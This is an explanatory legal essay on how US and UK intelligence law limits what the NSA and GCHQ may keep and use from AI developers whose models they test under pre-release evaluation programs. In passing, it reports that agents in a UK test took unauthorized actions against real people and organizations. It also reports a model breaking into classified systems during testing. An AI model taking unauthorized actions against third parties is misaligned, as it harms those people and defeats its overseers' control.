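# Intelligence-law limits on what the NSA and GCHQ may keep and use from AI companies whose models they evaluate

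## What does a signals-intelligence agency receive when it tests a company's AI model?

The National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in the United Kingdom are signals-intelligence agencies, which produce intelligence from communications and other electronic signals, mostly foreign ones. In 2026 both are also involved in testing frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Private companies, most of them American, own these models, and some models go to government testers before public release. A company that submits a model reveals trade secrets, and sometimes hazards, that it shows to almost nobody else. Whether intelligence law limits what the agencies may keep, and what they may do with it, depends on what they receive. "Evaluation material" here means everything an agency obtains through testing, whether the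 company provided it or the testers produced it.

### Two jobs in one agency

The NSA and GCHQ each spy on foreign communications and protect their own country's systems. In the United States, one person is in charge of both. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) before his confirmation, Joshua Rudd, now the NSA Director, listed four roles that come with the post: Director of the NSA; Chief of the Central Security Service, which ties the NSA to the armed forces' own code-breaking units; Commander of U.S. Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defense force; and National Manager, who protects the government's national security computer systems. GCHQ's protective arm is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British public bodies and companies on defending their networks.

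An agency's defenders and spies need the same knowledge, but often for opposite purposes. A defender who learns of an unknown flaw in widely used software wants the maker to fix it, while a spy may prefer that it stay open. Both can use an AI model that is good at finding such flaws, a description of how the company built it, and a list of the people who use it. So a company that gives the defenders access to its model to make it safer has reason to ask whether the agency's spies will also benefit.

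The NSA already has both defensive and intelligence uses for one company's model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, drawing on New York Times reporting, describes the agency's experiments with Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The agency uses Mythos to test the defenses of U.S. military networks and is evaluating how well it can spot weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This work is evidence that the agency's intelligence side would be interested in what companies provide for pre-release testing. It is not evidence that any of that material has reached the intelligence side, because the work rests on a separate arrangement with Anthropic.

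### Executive Order 14409

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, governs American testing. It gave three officials 60 days to build the system: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA Director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

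They had to start by creating a classified process for benchmarking a model's advanced cyber capabilities and setting a threshold for it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director decides which models pass, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others. Developers see the assessments only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* that developers can decline the program but not the label.

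The label alone does not oblige a company to do anything, and section 3(c) bars reading the order as creating a mandatory license. The steps that follow are voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", early users whom the developer and the government select together. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing. His adviser David Sacks, whom Breaking Defense describes as reportedly the draft's leading opponent, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

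The order protects the company in a single phrase, which makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, the protection of intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirement on use is the one that matters for what intelligence officers may do with the material, because the NSA could keep everything it receives secret and still use the model for its own purposes. Only a limit on use would prevent that, and the order leaves the content of the limit to be written elsewhere (its legal force is a further problem).

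The phrase also has gaps. It applies to the access that a company gives to a covered frontier model, but not to the earlier step in which a company asks whether its model qualifies, even though the company may already have to show test results, documents or the model itself at that stage. The 30 days set only the length of the government's head start, and the order does not require officials to return or delete anything when they are over.

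The framework that the officials later wrote may fill both gaps, but the public cannot tell. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, from Axios, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and cites a White House official who said the framework was complete by the August deadline. Three people familiar with the discussions then told Axios, in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, that the administration would not publish it and that only participating companies would get the details. It was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, and on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still did not know. The administration chose to keep the framework secret, since the order classifies only the benchmark.

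Some of the contents have leaked. Several people who had been briefed on the White House meetings gave an outline to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models, meaning those whose developer keeps control of the underlying files, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It has no clear definition of either condition.
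- It leaves out open models, which anyone can download.
- During the 30 days the models sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models".
- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.
- The government would rather have a model close to release than an early version.

These security rules control who may access the model during the review, which matters to a company worried about theft by China or by a careless official. None of the leaked terms limits what the NSA may do with what it learns. The line about employees is unclear. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took it to mean that the company's own staff would have to restrict their use of the model while the government examined it, but the words fit government employees just as well. The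 sources also did not say whether the high-security environment belongs to the company, in which case the model stays with the company, or to the NSA, which would then hold a copy.

In late August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a public event, "We want access to all the models." He would not say whether any developer had yet given the agency an unreleased one, and Defense One found that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully running. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote on December 6 that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He does not name his sources or the models. If he is right, the agency has been regularly receiving unreleased models.

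The supply is also less voluntary than the order suggests. In June, the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market. It then worked with the company on their security before letting them return (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Part of what Anthropic offered in return was expanded early access for the U.S. government, according to a headline on the page of Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A company that has watched this happen to a competitor may not feel free to decline the 30 days.

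The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also tests companies' models. It signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) urged the White House to let CAISI keep working with the NSA. The order sets no terms for what CAISI and the NSA may share with each other, so a company that prefers to deal with a civilian agency cannot assume that its material will stay there.

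### NSPM-11, or the tester as customer

On June 5, three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum that instead aims to get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the agencies to give their staff broad access to the most advanced frontier models "without delay". It gave them 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they can adopt new models quickly and from several vendors.

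The same memorandum directs the NSA Director, together with the Secretaries of War and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, to form partnerships with willing companies through the AI Security Center, the NSA's unit for protecting AI systems. The partnerships are meant to help the companies guard their technology, including against distillation, in which an outsider trains a copycat model on the original model's answers. The partners may share threat intelligence, jointly attack models to find their weak points, vet staff, do research and secure data centers. An NSA team that does all this will learn many things about a company that are unrelated to any 30-day test.

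Section 4(f) sets up joint exchanges of AI data and models for use across the national security agencies. The NSA Director takes part "under his National Manager authorities", so his authority comes from his protective role, even though intelligence agencies are among the users. The exchanges must be consistent with existing law, but the section does not distinguish between models the government bought and models it received for testing.

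In June, Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) summarized a report, based on anonymous sources, that about six Anthropic engineers were working on site at the NSA to apply Mythos to intelligence work. At that point the NSA was Anthropic's customer, its prospective security partner and the judge of its next model, all at once. The agency can learn about a model in any of these roles, and the rules that apply to what it learns may depend on which role it was in.

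### The British arrangement

In Britain, testing starts with a civilian body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in November 2023. AISI has been a directorate of the science department. It may have moved, since in October 2026 it issued a press release with the Cabinet Office, the NCSC and a Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, but it remains in the civilian part of government. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

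What British testers can receive depends partly on the US government, as well as on the companies' goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let AISI test its new models. On October 11, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a report in The Telegraph that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

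GCHQ's role is less clear. The most direct evidence is one sentence in an April 2026 Axios article. *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that the NSA's counterparts in the UK, meaning GCHQ, have said they have access to Mythos through AISI. If this is accurate, Anthropic  gave a signals-intelligence agency access to its model when it gave access to a civilian institute, whether or not it knew. The article does not say whether the NCSC or GCHQ's intelligence side got the access, or what anyone did with it.

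The rest of the evidence concerns people and cooperation. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the NCSC works closely with AISI to monitor developments and address cyber threats. According to *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the NCSC and the science department also jointly run the center that tries out frontier models for defending government networks. AISI says its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was GCHQ's Chief AI Officer, and in 2024 it counted GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, among its outside advisers. None of this shows that GCHQ runs its own pre-release tests. On the public record, what it receives comes second-hand from AISI, which has the relationship with the companies. The NSA Director, by contrast, has a formal role in the testing.

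### Five kinds of evaluation material

Testers in either country can receive five kinds of things from a company: model weights; technical documents and correspondence; access to the model and its outputs; findings; and user records and training data. The law may treat these quite differently, and companies may hand over some readily and others only if forced.

Model weights are the billions of learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can keep running and altering the model even after the company objects, which makes weights the most valuable thing a developer owns. There is no confirmed case of a company giving a closed model's weights to the NSA, GCHQ or AISI. The executive order provides for "access", which Defense One says could mean three things: use through a service the company controls, a version installed inside a government environment, or access for security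 testing of classified networks. The indirect evidence is mixed. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that, according to Senator Mark Warner, Rudd said Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Tests on classified networks would be easier with a copy of the model inside them. But parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 that month because of the export controls on Anthropic. That would be odd if they had their own copy, unless they stopped using it for legal reasons. The best guess is that Anthropic kept control of the model, at least where those parts of the agency were concerned.

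Companies do hand over technical documents and correspondence. These include descriptions of a model's architecture and training, accounts of its safeguards, internal test results, and related emails and briefings. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and OpenAI gave it "non-public tooling and safeguard details", so it knows something of how the safeguards work and hence how one might get around them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies in the American program may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-teaming results (the outcome of staged attacks on the model). At least some companies also volunteer sensitive research. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI about their unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics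 behind encryption. Such a briefing contains no model weights or user data, but it may be worth more than either to a code-breaking agency.

Testers certainly get access to models and their outputs, including answers, computer code, and logs of what a model did as an agent. Their access can go well beyond a paying customer's. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute's staff test models on the open internet and with some safety filters disabled, to see the most the models can do. In July, agents in one such test took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. The institute cut off access to the models for all users later that day and briefed the NCSC, according to Pinsent Masons. American officials had early access to models too. OpenAI worked closely with them before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government its 3.5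 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini records, though neither case shows which agency did the testing. A tester who has saved a model's outputs still has them after access ends, including, for example, a working attack on a piece of software that an unfiltered model wrote on request.

Findings are what the testers conclude from the tests. Some concern the model itself, such as a way to talk it out of its safeguards. Others concern somebody else's software, because a model that is good at hacking finds flaws in programs that its developer neither wrote nor owns. In the British government's two trials of frontier models for cyber defense, the models helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office. AISI shares results with developers so that they can strengthen their safeguards. In the United States, the benchmark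 results are classified, and the NSA Director's side decides with its partners what developers see. The executive order also set up a clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and to coordinate their repair. The Treasury leads it, working with the NSA, CISA and others. It will matter for the law that the agency produces the findings itself, using something the company lent, whereas the company hands over the other material.

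The last kind is user records and training data. User records are the accounts, questions and conversations of a company's customers, and training data is the text and images a model learned from, much of it about identifiable people. There is no public evidence that a company has handed either to the NSA, GCHQ or AISI as part of a test. Testers have little need for user records, since they can write their own questions. The Congressional Research Service expects questions about training data, but a company could answer those without handing over the data itself. Small amounts could still arrive indirectly. Models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, so personal details can turn up in saved outputs. The partnerships against distillation are a likelier route. A company that suspects a foreign competitor of copying its model will look for evidence in its customer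 accounts, and would naturally show the NSA a list of those accounts and what their users asked. In September the NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026) announced a joint warning that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models. The announcement does not show that any developer supplied account records, which would have given a foreign-intelligence agency information about people who thought they were talking only to a chatbot.

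## Does Executive Order 12333 protect what a domestic AI company hands over?

Executive Order 12333 gives some protection to names, email addresses and account records that an AI company hands over, but probably little or none to model weights and training methods, which the company cares about far more. The rules under the order mainly protect the identities of Americans, and a trade secret is still valuable with the names removed.

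President Reagan signed *Executive Order 12333* in 1981, and it is still the general charter of American intelligence. The current version, from 2008, assigns each agency its work and limits how the agencies treat Americans. It directs the NSA to produce signals intelligence for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence (work against foreign spies), and it separately makes the NSA Director the National Manager. Because the order is not a statute, a president can change it without Congress. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

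### How section 2.3 works

Section 2.3 allows an intelligence agency to collect, keep or share "information concerning United States persons" only under procedures that the head of the agency or its department has established and the Attorney General has approved. The procedures must allow ten types of information, including public information, information collected with the consent of the person concerned, foreign intelligence, and information that an agency needs for its own administration.

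So the protection can be no stronger than the procedures. The NSA's are in Department of Defense (DoD) Manual 5240.01, *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2016), which Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Defense Secretary Ashton Carter approved. It replaced most of a 1982 set of rules. The NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3/Annotated DoDM 5240.01* (2022) is the agency's own copy of the manual, with NSA office names in place of the general ones.

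These rules give some ordinary words special meanings. The Intercept (2014) quoted a Defense Intelligence Agency handbook that advised readers of the 1982 version to "adjust your vocabulary", because the common meaning of a word could mislead them. Under the 2016 manual, a company's protection depends mostly on how the glossary defines "U.S. person", "collection", "U.S. person information" and "consent".

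### American companies and their foreign subsidiaries

Under the order, a company incorporated in the United States is a U.S. person unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have the same status as an American citizen. Foreign shareholders do not change that, and neither does a foreign government's minority stake, unless it gives that government control.

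The NSA's copy of the manual adds that a corporation or subsidiary incorporated abroad is not a U.S. person, even if an American company owns all of it. If an American developer does some of its research through a British or Irish subsidiary, the manual's rules on U.S. persons therefore do not cover information that identifies only the subsidiary. In practice, though, most documents will also identify the American parent, and the subsidiary's American staff are still U.S. persons.

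Under the manual, the agency also presumes that a person or organization in the United States is a U.S. person, and that anyone abroad is not, until it has specific information to the contrary. This helps an engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa, who is not legally a U.S. person, but works against an American in the London office, at least until the NSA learns that she is a citizen.

### What counts as collection

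Under the manual, the NSA collects information when it receives it, even if someone volunteered it and whether or not the agency keeps it. This definition benefits the company because the manual's rules on keeping and sharing information apply as soon as the files arrive, even though the company volunteered them. The manual calls such a company a "cooperating source", meaning a person or organization that knowingly and voluntarily provides information, or access to it, whether or not the agency asked first.

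The definition leaves out information that:

- only momentarily passes through an NSA computer system
- an NSA employee simply views or accesses on the internet, or in an outside forum or repository, without copying, saving, supplementing or using it
- another intelligence agency, or another part of defense intelligence, has shared with the NSA
- the NSA maintains for another government agency, without access to it for intelligence purposes.

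The rule on viewing matters most for AI because it may separate testing a model through a developer's interface from receiving its files. When NSA staff send questions to a model on the company's own servers, the agency never receives the weights, so it has not collected them. A tester who reads an answer without recording or using it may not have collected it either, although it is doubtful that a hosted model is a "forum or repository". But a benchmark requires somebody to record the answers and score them, which is surely use. Almost any serious test would therefore collect outputs, and a company that keeps the model on its own servers withholds only the weights. If the company instead installs a copy in an environment that the NSA runs, the NSA has received the weights and so collected them, even if it deletes them after 30 days.

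Whether the NSA "collects" a document that another agency sends it depends on whether the sender is part of the Intelligence Community. CAISI, the civilian testing center, is not, so if it forwards a developer's technical documents, the NSA collects them on receipt. If the CIA forwards the same documents, the NSA has not collected them, although the manual still limits how long it may keep any U.S. person information in them. The Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security both have roles in the testing program, and each has an intelligence office that is part of the Intelligence Community, while the rest of the department is not. The status of a file from either department may therefore depend on which office sent it.

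The rule on holding data for others could apply if the NSA only stored a dangerous model for CAISI, for example because CAISI lacked secure enough servers. The NSA would not have collected the model if nobody there had access to it for intelligence purposes. Because the rule depends on access, a promise by NSA analysts not to use a model they could open would probably not be enough.

This rule could not cover the AI data and model exchanges that the White House ordered in NSPM-11, at least where intelligence staff can use them, because their purpose is to serve "mission applications" across the national security agencies. The manual has separate provisions for such shared repositories. An agency that makes U.S. person information available to other participants has disseminated it and must follow the rules on sharing.

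### Are weights and training methods "U.S. person information"?

The manual's main protections may not apply to a company's material, even if it comes from a U.S. person and the NSA has collected it. The procedures on collecting, keeping and sharing cover only U.S. person information, which is information reasonably likely to identify one or more specific U.S. persons, alone or combined with other information. The manual's examples include names, unique titles, corporate identification numbers, financial information, street addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. The manual excludes references to a product by its brand or its manufacturer's name, such as "Ford Mustang" or "Boeing 737". When it is unclear whether information qualifies, a trained intelligence professional may have to assess the case.

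On its face, this definition protects information that identifies a company, but not the company's technical knowledge. In a document that describes a new way of training a model, the names of the company and the engineers who wrote the document are U.S. person information, but the method is not, because it doesn't identify anyone.

Under the manual's rule on sharing, the NSA should, where practicable, leave identifying details out of information it sends outside the agency if the rest makes sense without them. The rule does not apply to sharing with other intelligence agencies or with the company's consent. A report that "a U.S. company" trains its models in a certain way, followed by complete instructions, would satisfy the rule. Removing the name protects a private citizen whom a foreign official mentions on the telephone, but an AI developer has more to lose from disclosure of the instructions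 than of its name.

Weights are harder to classify. The file doesn't name its developer, but the definition also covers information that identifies someone in combination with other information. A set of weights is unique to one developer, and anyone who runs the model can ask it who made it. The weights probably still fall outside the definition, because "Claude" identifies a product just as "Boeing 737" does, and the manual excludes such product references even when everyone knows who the maker is.

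A better argument is that the weights must in some form contain personal details from the training data, since models can repeat them. If that makes the weights U.S. person information, the manual's rules would apply to the file, and the company would benefit from protection meant for other people. The NSA could reply that nobody can read a name in the weights, and that only an output containing a name identifies anyone. That reply is not conclusive, because the manual does not exempt information that the agency holds but cannot yet understand, such as an encrypted message.

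The NSA has an exemption for routine paperwork that would cover some of its correspondence with the company, even though emails are full of names, titles and telephone numbers. The policy to which the NSA attached its copy of the manual exempts "business information" from the manual's requirements on collecting, searching, keeping and sharing (NSA, 2022). This includes information that supports the agency's missions and research and that it collects for administrative purposes. The manual's examples of administrative information include correspondence files and records of contractors' performance. Emails that arrange a test would easily qualify. An engineer's explanation of how the company's safeguards work would not, or at least should not, because the NSA wants it for the test and not to run its own office.

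Most of the model's outputs don't meet the definition. A chemistry answer or a piece of attack code identifies no one, unless it repeats personal details. Logs from a model acting as an agent on the live internet are more likely to qualify, since they can record the internet addresses of American companies and people whose systems the model contacted.

The definition of collection covers information that the NSA receives or acquires, so it may not cover findings that the agency produces itself. A finding that prompts can bypass a model's safeguards, or that a program has a flaw, describes a product. But a finding that a named American hospital runs the flawed program identifies the hospital, which is a U.S. person.

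The manual gives the most protection to user records, which are among the materials testers need least. These records contain names, account details and internet addresses, which for American users are clearly U.S. person information. A large transfer would probably also raise what the manual calls special circumstances, which depend on the volume, proportion and sensitivity of the information about Americans, and on how intrusive the collection method is. The NSA Director or a delegate would then have to authorize the collection and consider extra safeguards. The same would be true of bulk training data, which testers also have little need for, if a company ever handed any over.

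### The wider reading

This is one reading of the text, and no published ruling applies these definitions to an AI model. A company's lawyer would start with section 2.3 of the order, which covers information "concerning" U.S. persons rather than "U.S. person information". In ordinary English, that includes an American corporation's trade secrets, whether or not its name appears on them. The manual uses the same broad phrase in its statement of policy, which authorizes the NSA to handle such information only under its procedures. If those procedures cover only identifying information, either they should be read broadly or the NSA has no authority under section 2.3 to take a company's secrets at all.

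The lawyer could add that the manual's purpose is to protect U.S. persons' privacy and their "constitutional and legal rights", which include a company's rights in its trade secrets, and that its procedures "will be interpreted in accordance with their stated purpose".

The narrower reading is still the more likely one. The Attorney General approved the manual's definitions along with its procedures to implement the order, so the definition of U.S. person information is the executive branch's considered view of what section 2.3 requires. The wider reading also leads to strange results. In its strict form, it would bar the NSA from reading the confidential manual for an American-made router, which contains no information about any person, unless some procedure allowed it. The definition also has a sensible purpose, since its drafters were concerned with stopping a foreign-intelligence agency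 from building files on Americans and did not have industrial secrets in mind.

Government officials would decide whether model weights identify their maker, and companies have no part in the procedure. Under the manual, questions of interpretation go to the NSA's lawyers and, if they cannot settle them, to the Pentagon's general counsel or its senior intelligence oversight official. The general counsel must consult the Assistant Attorney General for National Security on novel or significant interpretations, and this one seems novel enough to qualify.

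### What the company agreed to

The manual lists 13 categories of U.S. person information that the NSA may deliberately collect, including information obtained with consent. Under the manual, the NSA should first try public sources or the consent of the person concerned, then cooperating sources, and only then more intrusive techniques. Asking a developer for its model therefore follows the manual's preferred approach.

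Consent means an agreement by a person or organization that permits the agency to take "particular actions" affecting them. The word "particular" helps the company, because a developer that agrees to a 30-day test of its model's hacking ability has not obviously agreed to let analysts keep the technical documents and study them for other purposes. But much depends on the wording, and a developer that agrees to "evaluation and related national security purposes" has agreed to much more. In practice, the terms on use and nondisclosure that Executive Order 14409 calls for, together with any contract, would set the scope of consent.

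The manual also allows consent to be implied where the agency has given adequate notice that one action carries a presumption of consent to another, or where someone has published or otherwise stated an adequate policy. The agency's own lawyer decides whether the notice or policy is adequate before the agency relies on it. If, for example, the unpublished testing framework tells participants that submitting a model also permits other agencies to use the results, a company that read the clause and submitted its model anyway would have trouble arguing later that it had not consented.

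The NSA's policy is stricter than the manual here. Where staff need a consent agreement to acquire U.S. person information, the agreement must be express and in writing or electronic form, except in an emergency, and an NSA official must approve it before collection begins. The information must also be "appropriate for the purposes for which it is collected". That requirement is a useful check on what the agency collects, but it does not clearly bar later use for another purpose. An email or terms of service can count as the agreement, so a company's staff could consent in a routine message without the board seeing it.

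A developer can consent to the NSA collecting its own information, but not its customers' information. The manual's consent ground covers only information about a U.S. person "who has consented", so the NSA would need another ground to collect the customers' account records, such as foreign intelligence. If the developer suspects that a Chinese competitor is copying its model, records of the suspicious accounts contain information about the activities of a foreign organization. Records of Americans would qualify on this ground only if those Americans also fit one of the manual's categories, for example by acting on behalf of a foreign power.

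The NSA also doesn't always need consent. If a company provides information on its own initiative, the agency may keep it temporarily and evaluate it without first matching it to one of the 13 categories. It is debatable whether a handover under the testing program counts as the company's own initiative. The program is voluntary, but the government designed it, and the NSA wants every model. Under the manual, collection is intentional when the agency deliberately seeks the information, which it seems to be doing here.

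A company's consent matters even less after it releases a model, because the manual treats anything the public can subscribe to or buy as publicly available. The NSA can therefore buy an account and record a commercial model's answers, even if the company declined the early test. Declining lets the company withhold only its unreleased model and its documents.

Even with consent, the manual also requires the NSA to reasonably believe that U.S. person information is necessary for an authorized intelligence mission or function before intentionally collecting it. Deciding whether an American company's product is dangerously good at hacking does not sound like foreign intelligence. The NSA could say that the test serves an intelligence mission, but a wary developer fears exactly that. Otherwise, the NSA has to say that it is testing in some other capacity, and then the manual may not apply.

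### In which role does the NSA test models?

The manual governs intelligence activities, which it defines as those that defense bodies conduct under Executive Order 12333. It expressly excludes activities "fulfilling the responsibilities of the National Manager", the NSA Director's role in protecting national security systems. These are the computer systems the government uses for classified, military and intelligence work.

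The exclusion can be no wider than those responsibilities, which President Trump restated ten days after he signed the order on AI testing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) replaced the 1990 directive that the role was based on. Nearly all the duties in it concern the government's own systems. The National Manager sets encryption standards for those systems, issues emergency directives to the agencies that run them, evaluates and approves products to secure them, and assesses threats to them. The National Manager may also work with private companies, but only to carry out these duties.

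Some testing of AI models fits the job of protecting national security systems. If the government plans to use a model to defend its classified networks, somebody has to evaluate it first. A model that can break into those networks is a threat to them, and assessing such threats is part of the job. But the testing program goes further. The purposes of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), include hardening private systems as well as the government's. Early access for outside partners is meant partly to strengthen critical infrastructure. Testing whether a model endangers community banks has little to do with national security systems.

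The order does not say in which role the NSA acts. Section 3 names the NSA Director but never mentions the National Manager. NSPM-11 invokes the Director's "National Manager authorities" for the model exchanges and for a strategy on AI risk, but not in the next paragraph, which has the Director help write standard methods for testing AI, or in the one on security partnerships with AI companies. This suggests that the order on testing omits the role deliberately, or at least that testing does not automatically belong to the National Manager. The evidence is not strong, because different people may have drafted the two documents and the order preserves whatever authority an agency already has.

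If the NSA tests models as an intelligence agency, the manual applies in full. Rules approved by the Attorney General protect staff names, substantive correspondence and user records, and the NSA must identify an intelligence mission that makes it necessary to collect them deliberately. The manual probably gives weights and training methods no protection beyond the removal of the company's name.

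If the NSA tests as National Manager, the manual does not apply, including its rules on consent. The NSA's policy instead makes such work subject to the Privacy Act of 1974 and other applicable laws. The Privacy Act protects records about individual citizens and permanent residents, not records about companies. The manual probably also would not apply if the order created a separate task that belongs to neither role, because it lists National Manager work only as an example of the activities it excludes.

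This exclusion arguably conflicts with Executive Order 12333, which the manual implements. The order lists the National Manager role among the NSA Director's duties, and section 2.3 has no exception for it. On that reading, the NSA needs approved procedures for information about U.S. persons whichever role it is in. The government would presumably answer that the Attorney General approved the exclusion too.

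The manual leaves only a partial gap. When the Secretary of Defense has specifically authorized the NSA to do work other than intelligence, the agency must follow the policies for the department's non-intelligence bodies. The most likely one is *DoD Directive 5200.27* (1980), if it is still in force. It looks much stricter than the manual. Officials may acquire information about people and organizations outside the department only if it is essential to certain defense missions, and they must destroy it within 90 days unless a law requires them to keep it or the department has specifically authorized them to. The directive also protects organizations whether or not the information identifies them, so a company could argue that it covers a training method.

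The argument has two weaknesses. First, the directive expressly exempts the department's intelligence components, including the NSA. A lawyer could answer that the manual borrows the directive's rules for exactly this situation, but the NSA could just as well reply that a directive that exempts it cannot bind it. Second, the directive was written to deal with demonstrations, sabotage and investigations of staff, and the missions it permits do not include testing a commercial product. Applied literally, it might forbid the evaluation altogether, so the NSA's lawyers are unlikely to apply it that way.

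Material that the NSA first received as National Manager can later come under the manual. Under the NSA's policy, the manual applies whenever the work uses money that Congress appropriated for intelligence, or when someone makes cybersecurity information accessible to the agency's intelligence analysts. The policy allows material to move from the defensive side to the intelligence side, but the manual applies once it does. The manual places real restrictions on a list of the developer's American customers, but its restrictions on a description of how the developer trains its models would probably cover only the names of the people who wrote it.

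## How long may the NSA keep it, and may its intelligence branch use it?

Where the manual applies, the NSA may keep a developer's file for up to five years, or up to ten if the Director agrees, while it decides whether it can keep the file permanently. Its intelligence staff may use the file whenever their work requires it, because no rule in the manual limits use to the purpose for which the company provided it. The deadlines probably do little to limit how long the NSA may keep weights and training methods, since they apply only to information that identifies or may identify Americans.

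### Five years, and perhaps five more

Procedure 3 of the Department of Defense manual governs retention, which means keeping information on paper or electronically. It requires the NSA to "evaluate" anything that may contain U.S. person information, meaning to determine whether the agency may keep it permanently. This is unrelated to evaluating an AI model.

When someone volunteers information about a U.S. person (a term that includes American companies), the NSA must evaluate it promptly and may keep it for up to five years if the evaluation takes that long. The same rule applies to information the NSA deliberately sought, so the deadline doesn't depend on whether a developer in the testing program acted on its own initiative.

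The manual does not define "promptly". The official news article *DoD Releases Update of Manual Governing Defense Intelligence Activities* (Pellerin, 2016) lists prompt evaluation among the main changes from the 1982 rules, along with mandatory deletion of information that does not qualify for permanent retention.

Suppose a developer sent the NSA a technical file on September 1, 2026. The file explains how a new model's safeguards work and names the company and six of its engineers, all Americans.

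| Date | What the manual allows or requires | Who decides | What they must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2026 | The NSA receives the file and must evaluate it promptly. The five years begin. | NSA staff (the manual names no rank) | Whether the file meets the test for permanent retention |
| September 1, 2031 | The first period ends. The NSA must delete the U.S. person information unless it meets the test or the agency has an extension. | For an extension of up to five years, the NSA Director or a single delegate | That an authorized mission makes retention necessary; that the NSA will handle the file consistently with privacy and civil liberties; that the file is likely to contain valuable information that the NSA may collect |
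| September 1, 2036 | The longest extension ends, and the NSA must delete what does not meet the test. | For any further time, the Assistant Attorney General for National Security | The manual sets no specific finding |

An official who grants the extension must also consider extra safeguards, consult the agency's lawyers and privacy officials, and put all this in writing. The manual allows an extension "either at the time of collection or thereafter", so the Director could have approved ten years' retention on the day the file arrived, rather than waiting until 2031.

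Keeping the information beyond 2036 requires an exception to policy. The NSA's lawyers send the request to the Pentagon's senior intelligence oversight official, who presents it to the Secretary of Defense. The Assistant Attorney General must approve it. If a threat is too immediate or grave to wait for this process, the NSA Director can approve an exception alone and notify the others afterwards.

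These periods are upper limits, so a company's agreement with the NSA could set a much earlier deadline. Without such a term, the manual's first fixed deadline comes almost five years after the 30 days of early access end.

Some evaluation material has a different deadline:

- If the file concerns only the developer's British subsidiary, which is not a U.S. person, but may also contain information about Americans, the NSA may keep it for evaluation for up to 25 years, until September 1, 2051.
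- If the developer hands over so many customer records that the transfer counts as a special circumstances collection, the period is still five years, but the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security decides on any extension, and not the NSA Director.
- If another intelligence agency passed on the file unevaluated, the NSA may keep it only as long as that agency could.
- If the material includes telephone or electronic communications that fall under section 309 of the 2015 Intelligence Authorization Act, the NSA must also meet that statute's conditions to keep them for more than five years. Customers' conversations with a chatbot might qualify.

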